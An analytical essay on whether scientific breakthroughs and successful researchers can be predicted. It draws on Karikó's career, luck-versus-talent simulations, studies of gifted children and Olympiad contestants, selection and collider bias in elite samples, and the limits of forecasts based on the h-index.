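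While looking for the cause of the immune reaction, Karikó and Weissman noticed that one type of RNA didn't provoke it. Karikó realised that this RNA contained many slightly altered building blocks. She and Weissman replaced one of the normal building blocks in mRNA, uridine, with a variant called pseudouridine. The immune reaction largely disappeared, and cells made more protein from the altered mRNA.

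They published the first result in 2005 and expected conference invitations, but none came. In 2009, Karikó asked for her old position back and, by her account, was told she was "not faculty quality". Recognition began in 2010, when Derrick Rossi, then at Harvard, used the altered mRNA to turn adult cells into stem cells. His result drew biologists' attention and helped launch Moderna. Karikó joined BioNTech in 2013, and the technology was ready by the time the pandemic began in 2020.

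Suppose someone as able and determined as Karikó would get past each of the six points four times out of five. If the points were independent, she would get past all six only about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). On those odds, even a funder who had judged her ability perfectly in 1985 would have concluded that she would probably not succeed. This estimate is rough because the four-in-five figure is invented, and a setback at one point might have led her to another laboratory instead of out of research.

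The vaccines might still have been developed if her work had ended. The UBC Life Sciences Institute describes them as the work of hundreds of scientists over decades, and says the fat bubbles that carry the mRNA into cells came from Pieter Cullis's laboratory in Vancouver and companies he founded. Robert Malone had experimented much earlier with mRNA and positively charged fat bubbles developed by Philip Felgner, according to UCI News' *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021). Nobody knows whether or when another group would have thought of altering mRNA's building blocks.

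People tell Karikó's story because it ended well, but few record the careers of people who left research after a similar setback. One exception is Douglas Prasher, who cloned the gene for a fluorescent protein. Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* (2023) recounts that he couldn't get NIH funding and ended up driving a courtesy car for a dealership in Alabama, while others won a Nobel Prize for work that relied on his. The essay lists many such cases and notes that they may be unrepresentative. It recommends comparing rejected projects that later succeeded with similar proposals from the same time, to see whether reviewers could have told them apart.

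### Chaos, randomness and missing information

It is tempting to call a career like Karikó's chaotic, but chaos has an exact meaning. A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules, stays within limits, and turns small differences in its starting conditions into large ones. On average, a small difference δ₀ grows exponentially at first:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt), with λ > 0.

If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches Δ, it works only until about

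T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

A short formula can produce chaos. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Starting from 0.3 and from 0.3001, both sequences are at about 0.99 after three steps. After twelve steps, one is at 0.55 and the other at 0.15. In a system where errors double every year, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten years.

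A purely random outcome can't be predicted even with perfect measurement, because it isn't fixed in advance. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* uses rolling dice as an example of a completely unpredictable system, and contrasts it with chaos, where short-term forecasts can succeed. When a forecaster is only missing information, someone with the right facts may be able to predict the outcome perfectly. The astronomers who discovered pulsars by accident were surprised partly because they hadn't read a prediction from three decades earlier.

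The evidence on discovery clearly shows that some information is missing. Success in science also often looks random in publication records, as in the random-impact rule, but hidden causes or chaos could produce the same pattern. The case for chaos rests only on analogy. To demonstrate it, researchers would need to know the rules that careers follow, or watch many nearly identical careers drift apart at a measurable rate. A case history like Karikó's supports the weaker claim that small events had large consequences.

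### An experiment with parallel worlds

Nobody can rerun a scientific career, but *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that reran a small music market. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

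Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Salganik and colleagues used these participants' downloads to measure each song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who chose independently. They randomly divided the other participants into eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any difference between the worlds came from who happened to arrive and what they chose.

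In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular songs less popular, than among the people who chose independently. Which songs became popular also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When a second version of the experiment listed the songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and less predictable.

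*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, swapped the download counts so that unpopular songs looked popular and popular ones unpopular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The differences between worlds in these experiments came from randomness that grew through imitation, not from chaos. The worlds started out identical, and different people then arrived at random. Nobody could have predicted the differences from knowledge of the songs alone, and Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts so often fail to predict hits.

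The experiment applies to science most directly in how people receive existing work. Researchers can see which papers others cite, so two papers of similar merit could end up with very different citation counts just because of who read them first. The Matthew effect would then widen the gap. If we use extreme citation counts to identify breakthroughs, we may therefore credit some researchers who were merely lucky. But researchers can test whether a vaccine protects people, regardless of how many of them admire it, and there is no similar test for songs. The experiment also doesn't show who makes a discovery, because all 48 songs existed before it began.

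### A simulation of talent and luck

Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, simulated the careers of 1,000 people to find out whether the most talented become the most successful. The people are scattered over a square grid. Their talent follows a bell curve between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital, which stands for wealth or success, and works for 40 years, simulated in half-year steps.

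Meanwhile, 500 events move around the grid at random, half of them lucky and half unlucky. When an unlucky event comes close to someone, that person's capital halves. When a lucky event comes close, the capital doubles with a probability equal to the person's talent, and otherwise stays the same. Talent therefore helps people use opportunities, but not find more of them or avoid misfortune.

In a typical run of the simulation, the richest 20 people ended up with 44% of all capital. The richest person had 2,560 units and a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units. Over 100 runs, someone with a talent above 0.8 finished richest in only 3%. Pluchino and colleagues concluded that luck matters more than talent for reaching great success.

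However, few winners are very talented partly because few people are. Only about 2.3% of the simulated population has a talent above 0.8. A funder needs to know how much talent raises one person's chance of coming first, which we can work out by comparing the winners with everyone else. Over 10,000 runs, the winners' talent followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Dividing this curve by the population's shows that someone with a talent of 0.8 was about three times as likely to come first as someone with a talent of 0.6. The chance kept rising up to a talent of about 0.95. Pluchino and colleagues do say that talented individuals have better prospects, but the headline result about mediocre winners makes this easy to miss.

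Critics object that the simulation's rules guarantee its conclusion. *A Critical Response* estimates that someone at the 95th percentile of talent has a 6.1% chance of doubling their capital at each step, compared with 3.4% for someone at the 5th percentile. Pluchino and colleagues' own counts imply an even smaller gap. In their typical run, people averaged 1.35 lucky events per career, so the more talented person could expect about 1.0 doublings and the less talented one about 0.6. By contrast, the number of lucky events ranged from zero to ten. *The Role of Luck in Life is Still Misunderstood* similarly argues that inequality is inevitable when capital doubles and halves.

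The objection is right about the size of the effect. In the simulation, one standard deviation of talent raises a person's typical final capital by only about 10%. Among the physicists in Sinatra and colleagues' study, one standard deviation of Q raised the citations of every paper by about 60%. Q may include advantages other than talent, but the comparison shows how much the simulation's result depends on a number that Pluchino and colleagues simply chose. In *Talent vs Luck model*, a programmer rebuilt the simulation and found the results fairly robust to changes in the assumptions, but still considered it too abstract to guide policy. The simulation is best read as a proof that people of average talent can become extremely successful even when talent follows a bell curve, but it doesn't show how often this happens in science.

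All three of its creators later worked with Sobkowicz, Frank and others on *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019), which modelled a tournament in which performance combines talent and luck. They compared the model with data from 100-metre races and found that luck made a small but real contribution to the best sprinters' performance. Because athletics controls outside influences unusually strictly, they suggest that luck probably matters at least this much in other fields.

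### Simultaneous discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases and asked whether inventions are inevitable. Merton argued in 1961 that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by someone else if that person had not made them.

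If they are right, people can foresee a discovery without being able to predict who will make it. Once the necessary ideas and instruments exist, several groups may be close to the same result, and small accidents determine which publishes first. With five equally well-placed groups, even the best forecaster would pick the right one only one time in five. A funder's choice of group would also matter less, because another group would soon make the same discovery.

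Simultaneous discoveries don't prove that discoveries are inevitable. Suppose the number of groups that independently make each possible discovery varies at random, with an average of one. Then 37% of possible discoveries are made by nobody, 37% by one group, and 26% by two or more. About 42% of the discoveries made would be simultaneous, even though more than a third of the possible ones never happened.

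It can also be hard to say whether two people discovered the same thing. Yaqub cites Susan Cozzens's suggestion that scientists partly create simultaneous discoveries after the fact, when they settle disputes over who was first and how similar the results were.

### Forecasts of research areas

Forecasts of research areas test the claim more directly. If discoveries come from conditions that many people share, signs of them should appear in the literature before anyone can say who will make them.

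*Making Our Own Luck* describes a biomedical method that detects bursts of papers on fast-changing topics. It measures how many of a topic's papers are new, how many come from other topics, and how influential each one is. Its developers found 18 such signals in data from 1994 to 1997 and traced 17 of them to later breakthroughs, including super-resolution microscopy and the directed evolution of proteins. The exception was a group of painkillers that included Vioxx, which its maker withdrew after researchers linked it to serious heart problems.

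A precision of 17 out of 18 would be remarkable for such rare events, but the team decided with hindsight what counted as a breakthrough. One of the 17 was a set of questionnaires on the quality of life of people with HIV, though the team could find no significant recognition of it. The test also didn't measure recall, so we don't know how many breakthroughs the method missed.

In at least one case, the signal came after the discovery. In 1994, Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues identified the gene for leptin, a hormone that controls appetite, and in 1995 several groups showed what the hormone did. The signal appeared in data from 1996, by which time other scientists had rushed into the field. That was too late to predict who would discover leptin, but 14 years before Friedman shared a major prize for it. A funder could use such a signal to support the work that follows a discovery, or to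 find discoverers whom prize committees haven't yet noticed.

Kris Willis, the former NIH official who wrote the account, proposes a better test. Funders would take about 30 topics that showed the signal between 2018 and 2023, choose half at random, and support them at about $300 million a year for a decade. Comparing the two halves would show whether the extra money produced more breakthroughs or earlier ones. He adds that programme managers would still have to recruit the right researchers.

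Gracia judges forecasts by a simpler outcome, counting a topic as a success if its yearly number of papers at least triples within about three years and reaches 100. Before building his own detector, he tried a published method called burst detection, which looks for sudden surges in a stream of documents. He didn't tune it, and 45 of its 120 picks succeeded, whereas 120 random picks from all topics would have produced 1.8 successes on average. So even a public method can predict the growth of research topics quite well. But a topic can grow because of a fashion or an epidemic, so predicting growth isn't the same as predicting breakthroughs.

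There is not yet convincing evidence for Gracia's own detector, whose design he keeps secret. He has sealed six lists of predictions and published digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can check later that he hasn't changed them. He will judge five of the lists in early 2029 and the sixth in early 2030. Only two of the six test the exact version that did so well on past data.

He also tested whether an early signal could predict which candidates within a field would succeed, using 125 drug molecules, of which 109 survived and 16 failed. When he compared a survivor with a failure, the survivor had the stronger early signal 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. With only 16 failures, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%, so the signal might still have some value. The test involved molecules, not people, but a funder who correctly foresees a rising topic must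 similarly choose among the researchers working on it.

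## What childhood and student promise reveals

A funder who knows which topic is rising must still choose people. Schools, scholarship funds and talent searches choose children and students long before they have published anything, using test scores, grades and competition results. Researchers have followed several such groups into adulthood, so we can compare early scores with later achievements.

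### Terman's gifted children

In 1921 the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began searching California's schools for highly intelligent children. Teachers named their brightest pupils, and Terman's assistants gave those pupils IQ tests. He enrolled about 1,500 children, most of them with an IQ of at least 135, which is roughly the top 1%. In *The Discovery and Encouragement of Exceptional Talent* (1954), Terman reported that 78 of about 800 men in the group had earned a PhD or its equivalent. He estimated that figures like this were 10 to 30 times higher than among men picked at random. But many of the children came from well-off families, so their IQ probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

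None of the children selected by the screening won a Nobel Prize, but it missed two California schoolboys, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both later won the physics prize. Shockley also later proposed that research abilities multiply together.

Terman's group was too small to show that IQ tests can't find great scientists, though people often tell this story to make that point. Only about one American in a million born in those years won a Nobel Prize in science. A test that selects the top 1% can raise the odds a hundredfold at most, and only if every future laureate passes it. Even then, Terman should have expected about 0.15 laureates among his 1,500 children (1,500 × 100 / 1,000,000), so a perfect test would probably have found none. The two misses are more informative because they show that some future laureates fail such a screening, although they don't show how many do.

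### Differences within the top 1%

Some writers accept that intelligence matters in research but think it stops mattering above a certain level. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, quote several of them, including Malcolm Gladwell, who put the level at an IQ of about 120. Kell and Wai reply that studies of experts can easily miss the effect of a trait because of range restriction. Among professional basketball players, for example, the correlation between height and performance is trivial and sometimes negative, although being tall plainly helps people become professionals.

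The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, avoids this problem by starting with children who vary a great deal within the top 1%. Its researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for students about five years older. The exam was hard enough to separate children who would all have got nearly full marks on a test for their own age. Kell and Wai compare three cohorts from the study:

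| Childhood score | Doctorate | At least one research paper | Grant from the US National Science Foundation | At least one patent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 1% (tested 1972–74) | 24% | 21.2% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Top 0.5% (tested 1976–79) | 31.4% | 32.2% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Top 0.01% (tested 1980–83) | 44% | 24% | 6% | 15% |
| US population | about 2% | below 2% | below 2% | about 1% |

Doctorates, grants and patents become more common from each cohort to the next, with no sign that ability stops mattering above some level. But the highest-scoring cohort was less likely to have published a research paper than the middle one. Age may be part of the reason. The first cohort was 53 on average when researchers counted its achievements, while the third was in its late forties at most. The cohorts also grew up at different times, so changes in education or the job market could explain some of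 the differences between them.

One paper or one patent is far from a breakthrough, but the figures show how well a childhood test can identify future researchers and inventors. If 1% of Americans hold a patent and 5.4% of the top-scoring 1% do, then a programme that admitted all of these top scorers and nobody else would reach only about 5.4% of future patent holders. Restricting admission to the top 0.01% would raise precision, because members would be 15 times as likely as the average American to hold a patent, but the programme would then reach only about 0.15% of patent holders. The most important inventors may be more concentrated among top scorers than patent holders in general are, but these data don't measure that.

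### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad tests something closer to research. Each country sends up to six secondary-school students, who work on six hard problems over two days and can score up to 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced the careers of about 4,700 contestants from 1981 to 2000. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. If these percentages compound, a student who scores 20 points more than another can expect about 1.7 times as many publications and 2.4 times as many citations.

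This is a strong result for such a select group. Every participant was already among the best few students in their country, and such a narrow range of ability should have weakened the correlation. Agarwal and Gaule also found that gold medallists were 50 times as likely as people with PhDs from top-ten mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Most gold medallists still never win one, because there are at most four every four years.

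Early prediction may be easiest in mathematics. Olympiad problems have something in common with professional work, and a teenager can attempt them without a laboratory. School competitions don't test for the kind of observation Karikó and Weissman made when they noticed that one type of RNA did not provoke an immune reaction.

### Turnover between early and later elites

A recent review seems to contradict these studies. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who had reached the top in science, music, chess, sport and other fields. They concluded that early stars and adult stars are mostly different people, and that among the best adults, those with higher peak performance tended to have performed less well early on.

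Their clearest data come from athletics. Of the juniors who competed internationally, 82% did not reach that level as adults, and 72% of adult internationals had not been junior internationals. Güllich and colleagues combined the two figures with a formula that simplifies to

overlap = 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1),

where P is the share of early stars who become adult stars and R is the share of adult stars who were early stars. With P = 0.18 and R = 0.28, the overlap is about 12%. In other words, of all the athletes who were ever in either group, 88% were in only one of them. The turnover was also close to 90% between the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten, and between top secondary students and top university students.

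This measure can show high turnover even when many early stars stay at the top. If half of all early stars stayed at the top and made up half of the adult stars, the formula would still count two thirds of the people as different. The result also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children by cognitive ability and the top 5% of earners in their thirties are 99% different people. But the second group is five times as large, so the figure would be 80% even if every one of those children became a top earner.

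For science, the review compares 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won. In the early part of the 28 years before the award or nomination, the laureates ranked lower by citations than the nominees. This is weak evidence about childhood or student promise, because someone who wins at 60 was already 32 at the start of that period. Güllich and colleagues took the values from a graph in an older study. They counted back from the award for laureates and from a nomination for the others, so the two groups may have been at different career stages.

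Another comparison found that 45 German Nobel laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students than 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award, and took longer to get their first full professorship. The combined difference was 0.41 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random and the scores followed a bell curve, the laureate would be the slower starter about 61% of the time. The evidence from chess is thinner, since it covers only 24 players. Those who reached the world's top three had ratings 62 points lower at age 14 than those who peaked between fourth and tenth.

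Güllich and colleagues suggest that trying several disciplines helps people find the one that suits them, makes them better at learning, and protects them from burnout. They cite evidence that scientists tend to explore before a hot streak, and that Nobel laureates had more outside pursuits than national academy members who had not won the prize. But biographers write more about laureates than about other scientists, so part of the difference could come from fuller records of laureates' lives.

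### Why most adult stars come from outside the early elite

The computer scientist Alex Dimakis objected to the review in a post quoted on bubbles.town, arguing in part that we should expect most adult stars to come from outside the early elite because so many more people are outside it. By the review's own figures, junior internationals were 49 times as likely as other young athletes to become senior internationals, yet more than 70% of senior internationals had not been junior internationals.

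To see how both can be true, imagine 100,000 young athletes, of whom 1,000 compete internationally as juniors. Suppose 18% of these juniors, or 180 people, succeed as adults. If they make up 28% of all adult internationals, the other 463 must come from the remaining 99,000 athletes, who each have a 0.47% chance of success. A junior international is then about 38 times as likely to succeed. The published figure of 49 is higher partly because it is a ratio of odds, which would be 47 in this example.

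Güllich and colleagues conclude that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion". Their data don't support this for a programme with a limited number of places. A programme with 1,000 places could expect 180 successes if it admitted junior internationals, and about five if it chose at random from the others. To do better by choosing from the others, it would need a way to identify those whose chance of success was more than 18%, compared with 0.47% for the group as a whole. Güllich and colleagues recommend looking for young people who practise several disciplines and whose early performance is above average but not outstanding. They give no figures for how many such people succeed.

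The turnover does matter for programmes that never reconsider their choices. A programme that picked its athletes at 14 and admitted nobody later would shut out most of the future elite, even if it had picked the best prospects at the time. That is a good reason to admit people at later ages too.

### How selecting only elites can reverse a relation

The other objection is to the claim that, among the best adults, higher peak performance goes with lower early performance. The behavioural geneticist Michel Nivard, quoted in *Selektions bias* on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, argues that early and adult performance go together in the population as a whole, and that the relation turns negative only because the review looks at elites. This is collider bias, which Dimakis called Berkson's paradox in making the same criticism. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) also raised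 it, remarking that short players seem to do well in professional basketball.

Suppose 10,000 researchers include 1,000 who had a strong start, and a study looks only at those who later won a major prize or were runners-up for it:

| | Prizewinners | Runners-up | Neither | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong start | 20 | 180 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary start | 45 | 90 | 8,865 | 9,000 |

Among all 10,000 people, strong starters are four times as likely as the others to win the prize (2% against 0.5%). But the study includes only 200 of the strong starters and 135 of the others, and in this group 10% of the strong starters won, compared with 33% of the others. An ordinary start therefore looks like an advantage in the study, although nobody in the example benefits from one.

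The reversal happens because a strong start multiplies people's chances of becoming runners-up by 18, but their chances of winning by only four. This is plausible if early promise brings scholarships, good posts and a reputation that help people become runners-up. A reader commenting on The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers* makes this condition explicit, saying that selection into the elite samples depends on both early and adult performance. Without a condition like this, looking only at elites need not produce a reversal. If early and adult performance follow bell curves and researchers select people by adult performance alone, those at the very top will still have had better starts, on average, than those just below them.

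The objection is stronger for some of the review's comparisons than for others. It fits the Nobel nominees, because nominators rely partly on reputation, and early success helps build it. It could also fit national-level athletes, if training programmes support promising juniors who might otherwise have left the sport. It fits the chess comparison less well, because a player enters the world's top ten by adult rating alone. However, that comparison includes so few players that its result could easily be due to chance.

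*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on research into expertise, finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of an early advantage. It uses simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. The size of this distortion depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

Güllich and colleagues argued that a negative relation between early and peak performance can't be explained by range restriction or by regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. They are right that these two effects would normally weaken a positive relation without reversing it. But their argument doesn't address collider bias, which can turn a positive relation negative.

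The negative relation may therefore describe elite adults accurately without showing that a slow start helps anyone. It might also reflect a real difference between reaching the elite and reaching its very top. If winning a Nobel Prize takes more luck than becoming a respected nominee, strong starters will make up a smaller share of laureates than of nominees, even though a strong start raises everyone's chance of winning. The critics also haven't shown that broad early training is useless. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to compare similar children who received broad or narrow training, including those who never became elite.

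### People who never get the chance

These studies follow people whom someone had already noticed. A teacher had to nominate a child for Terman's tests, and a student can't enter the Olympiad unless their country sends a team. We need data on whole populations to estimate how many talented people go unnoticed.

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children whose parents were in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median. Among children who had gone to school in New York City, differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor. Children from low-income families who scored in the top 5% were no more likely to become inventors than children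 from affluent families who scored below average.

Exposure to inventors seems to explain part of the rest. Girls who grew up in places where many women worked on a particular technology were more likely to patent in that technology, while male inventors in the area had no such effect. Good schools or a rich neighbourhood are unlikely to produce such a specific pattern. Bell and colleagues calculated that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families.

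Agarwal and Gaule compared Olympiad participants who had earned the same score as teenagers. Those from low-income countries went on to produce about 35% fewer mathematics publications, and received over 50% fewer citations, than those from high-income countries. If students in poorer countries also had less coaching, the same score may represent more talent, and the loss would be larger than these figures.

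Nobel laureates' family backgrounds show a similar imbalance. *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences* (Paul Novosad, Sam Asher and colleagues, 2024) uses fathers' occupations to estimate how laureates' families ranked in their societies. The average laureate's father was at about the 87th percentile by income, and about half of the laureates came from the top 5% of families. A child from one of those families was about 19 times as likely to win as a child from the other 95%. Some of this advantage may come from abilities that parents pass on through genes or upbringing, so we can't treat the whole gap as wasted talent. Judging by the New York test scores, measured early ability is unlikely to explain all of it, at least for inventors.

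### Searching more widely or ranking more finely

A programme that wants better people can rank its current candidates more accurately or look for candidates it has missed. Suppose it has 100 places and 10,000 candidates, and chooses by a test that correlates at 0.50 with their potential. If test scores and potential both follow a bell curve, the people it picks will average 1.33 standard deviations above the mean in potential. Adding another 10,000 equally able candidates raises this to 1.45, as would improving the test's correlation to 0.54. By this measure, the wider search brings a useful but not dramatic improvement.

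The case for it is much stronger when we consider how much difference the support makes. A talented student in a rich country who narrowly misses one scholarship will often find another, while an equally talented student in a poor country may have no alternative. Suppose that, without help, the first would go on to receive 100 citations and the second 50, in line with the gap Agarwal and Gaule found. If a scholarship adds five citations for the first student and closes half of the gap for the second, the second gains 25 citations, five times as many as the first. These effects are invented, but they show why ranking the visible candidates more finely can add little, since it mostly changes which of several well-placed people receives the money.

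The strongest evidence against a wider search would be a finding that support doesn't close the gap. Strong students in poorer countries may choose medicine or engineering because these careers pay better, and a mathematics scholarship might not change their minds. Funders could test this by offering scholarships to a random selection of students from poorer countries who have equally high Olympiad scores, and comparing their later work with that of the students who weren't selected.

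The gain would also shrink if the new candidates had less potential on average. If their average were half a standard deviation lower, only about 0.1% of them would clear a bar that 0.5% of the original candidates clear. The gain would also be smaller if the test predicted less well in the new group, perhaps because only some students had been coached for it. And if exposure matters as much as Bell and colleagues' results suggest, testing more children won't be enough, because many of the promising ones will also need to meet people who do research.

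Finally, Bell and colleagues' fourfold estimate is for the number of inventors, not breakthroughs. If several groups are often close to the same discovery, some of the additional inventors would only make discoveries slightly sooner than others would have, so the number of breakthroughs would rise by less than the number of inventors.

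## What a publication record predicts

Most researchers have published something by the time a university or funder considers them for a major post or grant, so committees no longer need to rely on school results. A forecast from publication data has four parts. The inputs are facts known when the forecast is made, such as how many papers someone has written. The target is the later outcome, and the time horizon is how far ahead it lies. The test compares the forecast with what happened, preferably for people whose data were not used to build the formula. The choice of target matters because some outcomes are easy to predict for reasons that have little to do with future work.

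### A formula for the h-index

In 2012 Daniel Acuna, Stefano Allesina and Konrad Kording published a formula in *Nature* that predicts a scientist's future h-index (someone with an h-index of 12 has 12 papers with at least 12 citations each). According to The Transmitter's *Crystal ball*, they took the names of more than 38,000 biologists from a website that lists scientists' mentors and students, and looked them up in Scopus, a database of papers and citations. KDnuggets' *Predicting If Scientists Will Become Stars* (2012) reports that they built and tested the formula on 3,293 scientists, of whom 3,085 were neuroscientists. They meant the formula for scientists who had published their first paper five to fifteen years earlier.

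The formula adds up five facts about a scientist, each multiplied by a weight:

h(t + Δt) = β₀ + β₁h(t) + β₂√n + β₃t + β₄j + β₅q

Here t is the number of years since the first paper, Δt is the time horizon, n is the number of papers, j is the number of different journals they appeared in, and q is the number of papers in high-impact journals. Linear regression finds the weights β that best fit careers whose outcomes are already known.

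*Auditing automated research assessment* (Gouveia, Silva and Amancio, 2026) reports that the formula reached an R² of 0.67 for neuroscientists when predicting five years ahead. R² is the share of the variance in the outcome that a forecast accounts for. At an R² of 0.67, typical errors are still 57% as large as those from predicting the average for everybody (√0.33 ≈ 0.57). Northwestern University announced in *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) that its researchers' formula was more than twice as accurate as the h-index alone.

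### Why a total that never falls looks predictable

Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, tried the same formula on 762 careers in physics, biology and mathematics. At first it did even better, with an R² of about 0.75 as much as fifteen years ahead for prominent physicists and cell biologists. But an h-index never falls, so the forecast counts past success again as future success.

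Penner and colleagues worked out how large this effect is in a simple model. Suppose each scientist's h-index grows every year by a random amount with variance σ², independent of all earlier years, and nobody has better prospects than anybody else. After t years, the variance of the h-index is tσ², and after t + Δt years it is (t + Δt)σ². The two totals have the first t years in common, so their covariance is tσ². The correlation between them is therefore √(t/(t + Δt)), and squaring it gives

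R² = t / (t + Δt).

For scientists ten years into their careers, the model's R² for a five-year forecast is 10/15, or 0.67. Acuna and his colleagues reported the same figure for neuroscientists, even though the model treats all scientists as equally promising. The exact match is partly a coincidence, because real gains differ between scientists and the original sample mixed people at different career stages. Still, an R² of 0.67 for a future h-index is not by itself evidence of foresight. The model also explains why the formula does worse for young researchers. Three years into a career, the R² for the same five-year forecast is only 3/8, or 0.38.

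Penner and colleagues checked this with scrambled versions of real careers. In one version, they invented physicists by drawing each year's gain in h-index at random from the gains of all the physicists. The invented physicists' current h-index predicted their future h-index better than the full formula did for real people. In another, they pooled all the papers published in the same year and redistributed them at random, so everyone had the same chance of receiving an important one, and R² was still high. Similarly, a stock market index's level today predicts its level 100 days later well, but that is little help to an investor, who needs to know the change.

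Mixing people of different ages makes the formula look even better. A scientist with fifteen years' experience will nearly always have a higher h-index in five years' time than one with two years' experience. Predicting this raises the formula's measured accuracy, although few committees have to choose between two such people. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact*, tested the formula on 100 assistant professors, two from each of the top 50 physics departments in the United States. Its predictions were respectable up to six years ahead when they pooled all career stages, but much worse when they used only what was known one, two or three years after each person's first paper, which is close to what a committee filling a junior post would know.

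Forecasts are much less accurate when the target is growth in the h-index. Penner and colleagues found that accuracy was lower still in samples of younger scientists. Among established scientists, accuracy no longer fell steadily for forecasts made earlier in a career; only those from the first two years of publishing were noticeably worse. Much of the apparent advantage of forecasting for older scientists had come from the h-index totals they had already built up.

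### Old papers and papers not yet written

Even a rise in the h-index can come from old work. A researcher with an h-index of 10 who never publishes again may well reach 13 as existing papers collect more citations. A university that hired this person at 10 would see the index rise but get no new research.

Mazloumian (2012), in *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, used ten indicators, including the h-index, number of papers and career length, to forecast scientists' citations. Together, the indicators accurately predicted future citations to papers the scientists had already published, but hardly predicted citations to their later papers. The best single indicator was the number of citations a scientist was receiving in the year of the forecast, and adding the other nine helped only a little.

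*Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?* (Dong, Johnson and Chawla, 2016) reports the same divide. Its model predicted authors' h-index five years ahead with an R² of 0.92. It also predicted which papers would count towards that future h-index, with an F₁ score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.99 for older papers and 0.77 for newly published ones. Even the lower score overstates how well the model would work for choosing people, because a new paper already has a topic, a journal and a list of authors, whereas a funder has to decide before anyone has written the paper.

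Penner and colleagues found slightly more predictability than Mazloumian did. They divided the first fifteen years of each career into three five-year periods, and counted only the citations that papers received in the same period they were published. For prominent physicists, the number of papers, citations and h-index in one period each correlated weakly but clearly with the same measure in the next. The correlations were much smaller in the samples of young researchers. Since the prominent scientists had all done well, Penner and colleagues treat the results for them as an upper limit for everyone else. One would also expect a weak relation from the Q-model, in which a scientist's early papers carry some information about Q but luck dominates any single paper.

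Two smaller studies found no relation, but neither rules one out. *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* compares junior faculty at the University of Nevada, Reno. Those who went on to succeed had started with an average h-index of 12.0, and the others with 10.7. Given the uncertainty in both averages, the true gap could be anything from about −2 to +5. *Sometimes the impact factor outshines the H index* (Hönekopp and Kleber, 2008) looks at articles by members of the editorial board of the journal *Retrovirology*. An article's chance of becoming a hit seemed unrelated to its author's eminence, and the journal it appeared in was a better predictor. But journals pick established scientists for their boards, so range restriction could have hidden a relation that exists among scientists in general.

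### How far output persists

The strongest evidence that records predict something concerns how much people publish. *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2025) followed 320,564 scientists from 38 mostly wealthy countries and 16 disciplines, all of whom had been publishing for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023. The study defined early career as the fifth to fourteenth years of publishing, mid-career as the fifteenth to twenty-fourth, and late career as 2019 to 2023. Papers in highly cited journals counted for more. The study ranked the scientists by this weighted output within each discipline at each stage and divided them into tenths.

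| Movement between tenths | Early to mid-career | Mid-career to late career |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top tenth to top tenth | 52.4% | 53.8% |
| Bottom tenth to bottom tenth | 37.4% | 30.7% |
| Bottom tenth to top tenth | 0.51% | 1.36% |
| Top tenth to bottom tenth | 0.26% | 0.69% |

Scientists in the top tenth by early output were about 100 times as likely as those in the bottom tenth to be in the top tenth by mid-career. Only 162 of the 32,063 scientists in the lowest group reached the top tenth. If early output had no predictive value, every figure in the table would be about 10%. A university that hired the top tenth by early output would have a precision of 52%, and its recall would be the same because the early and later groups are the same size.

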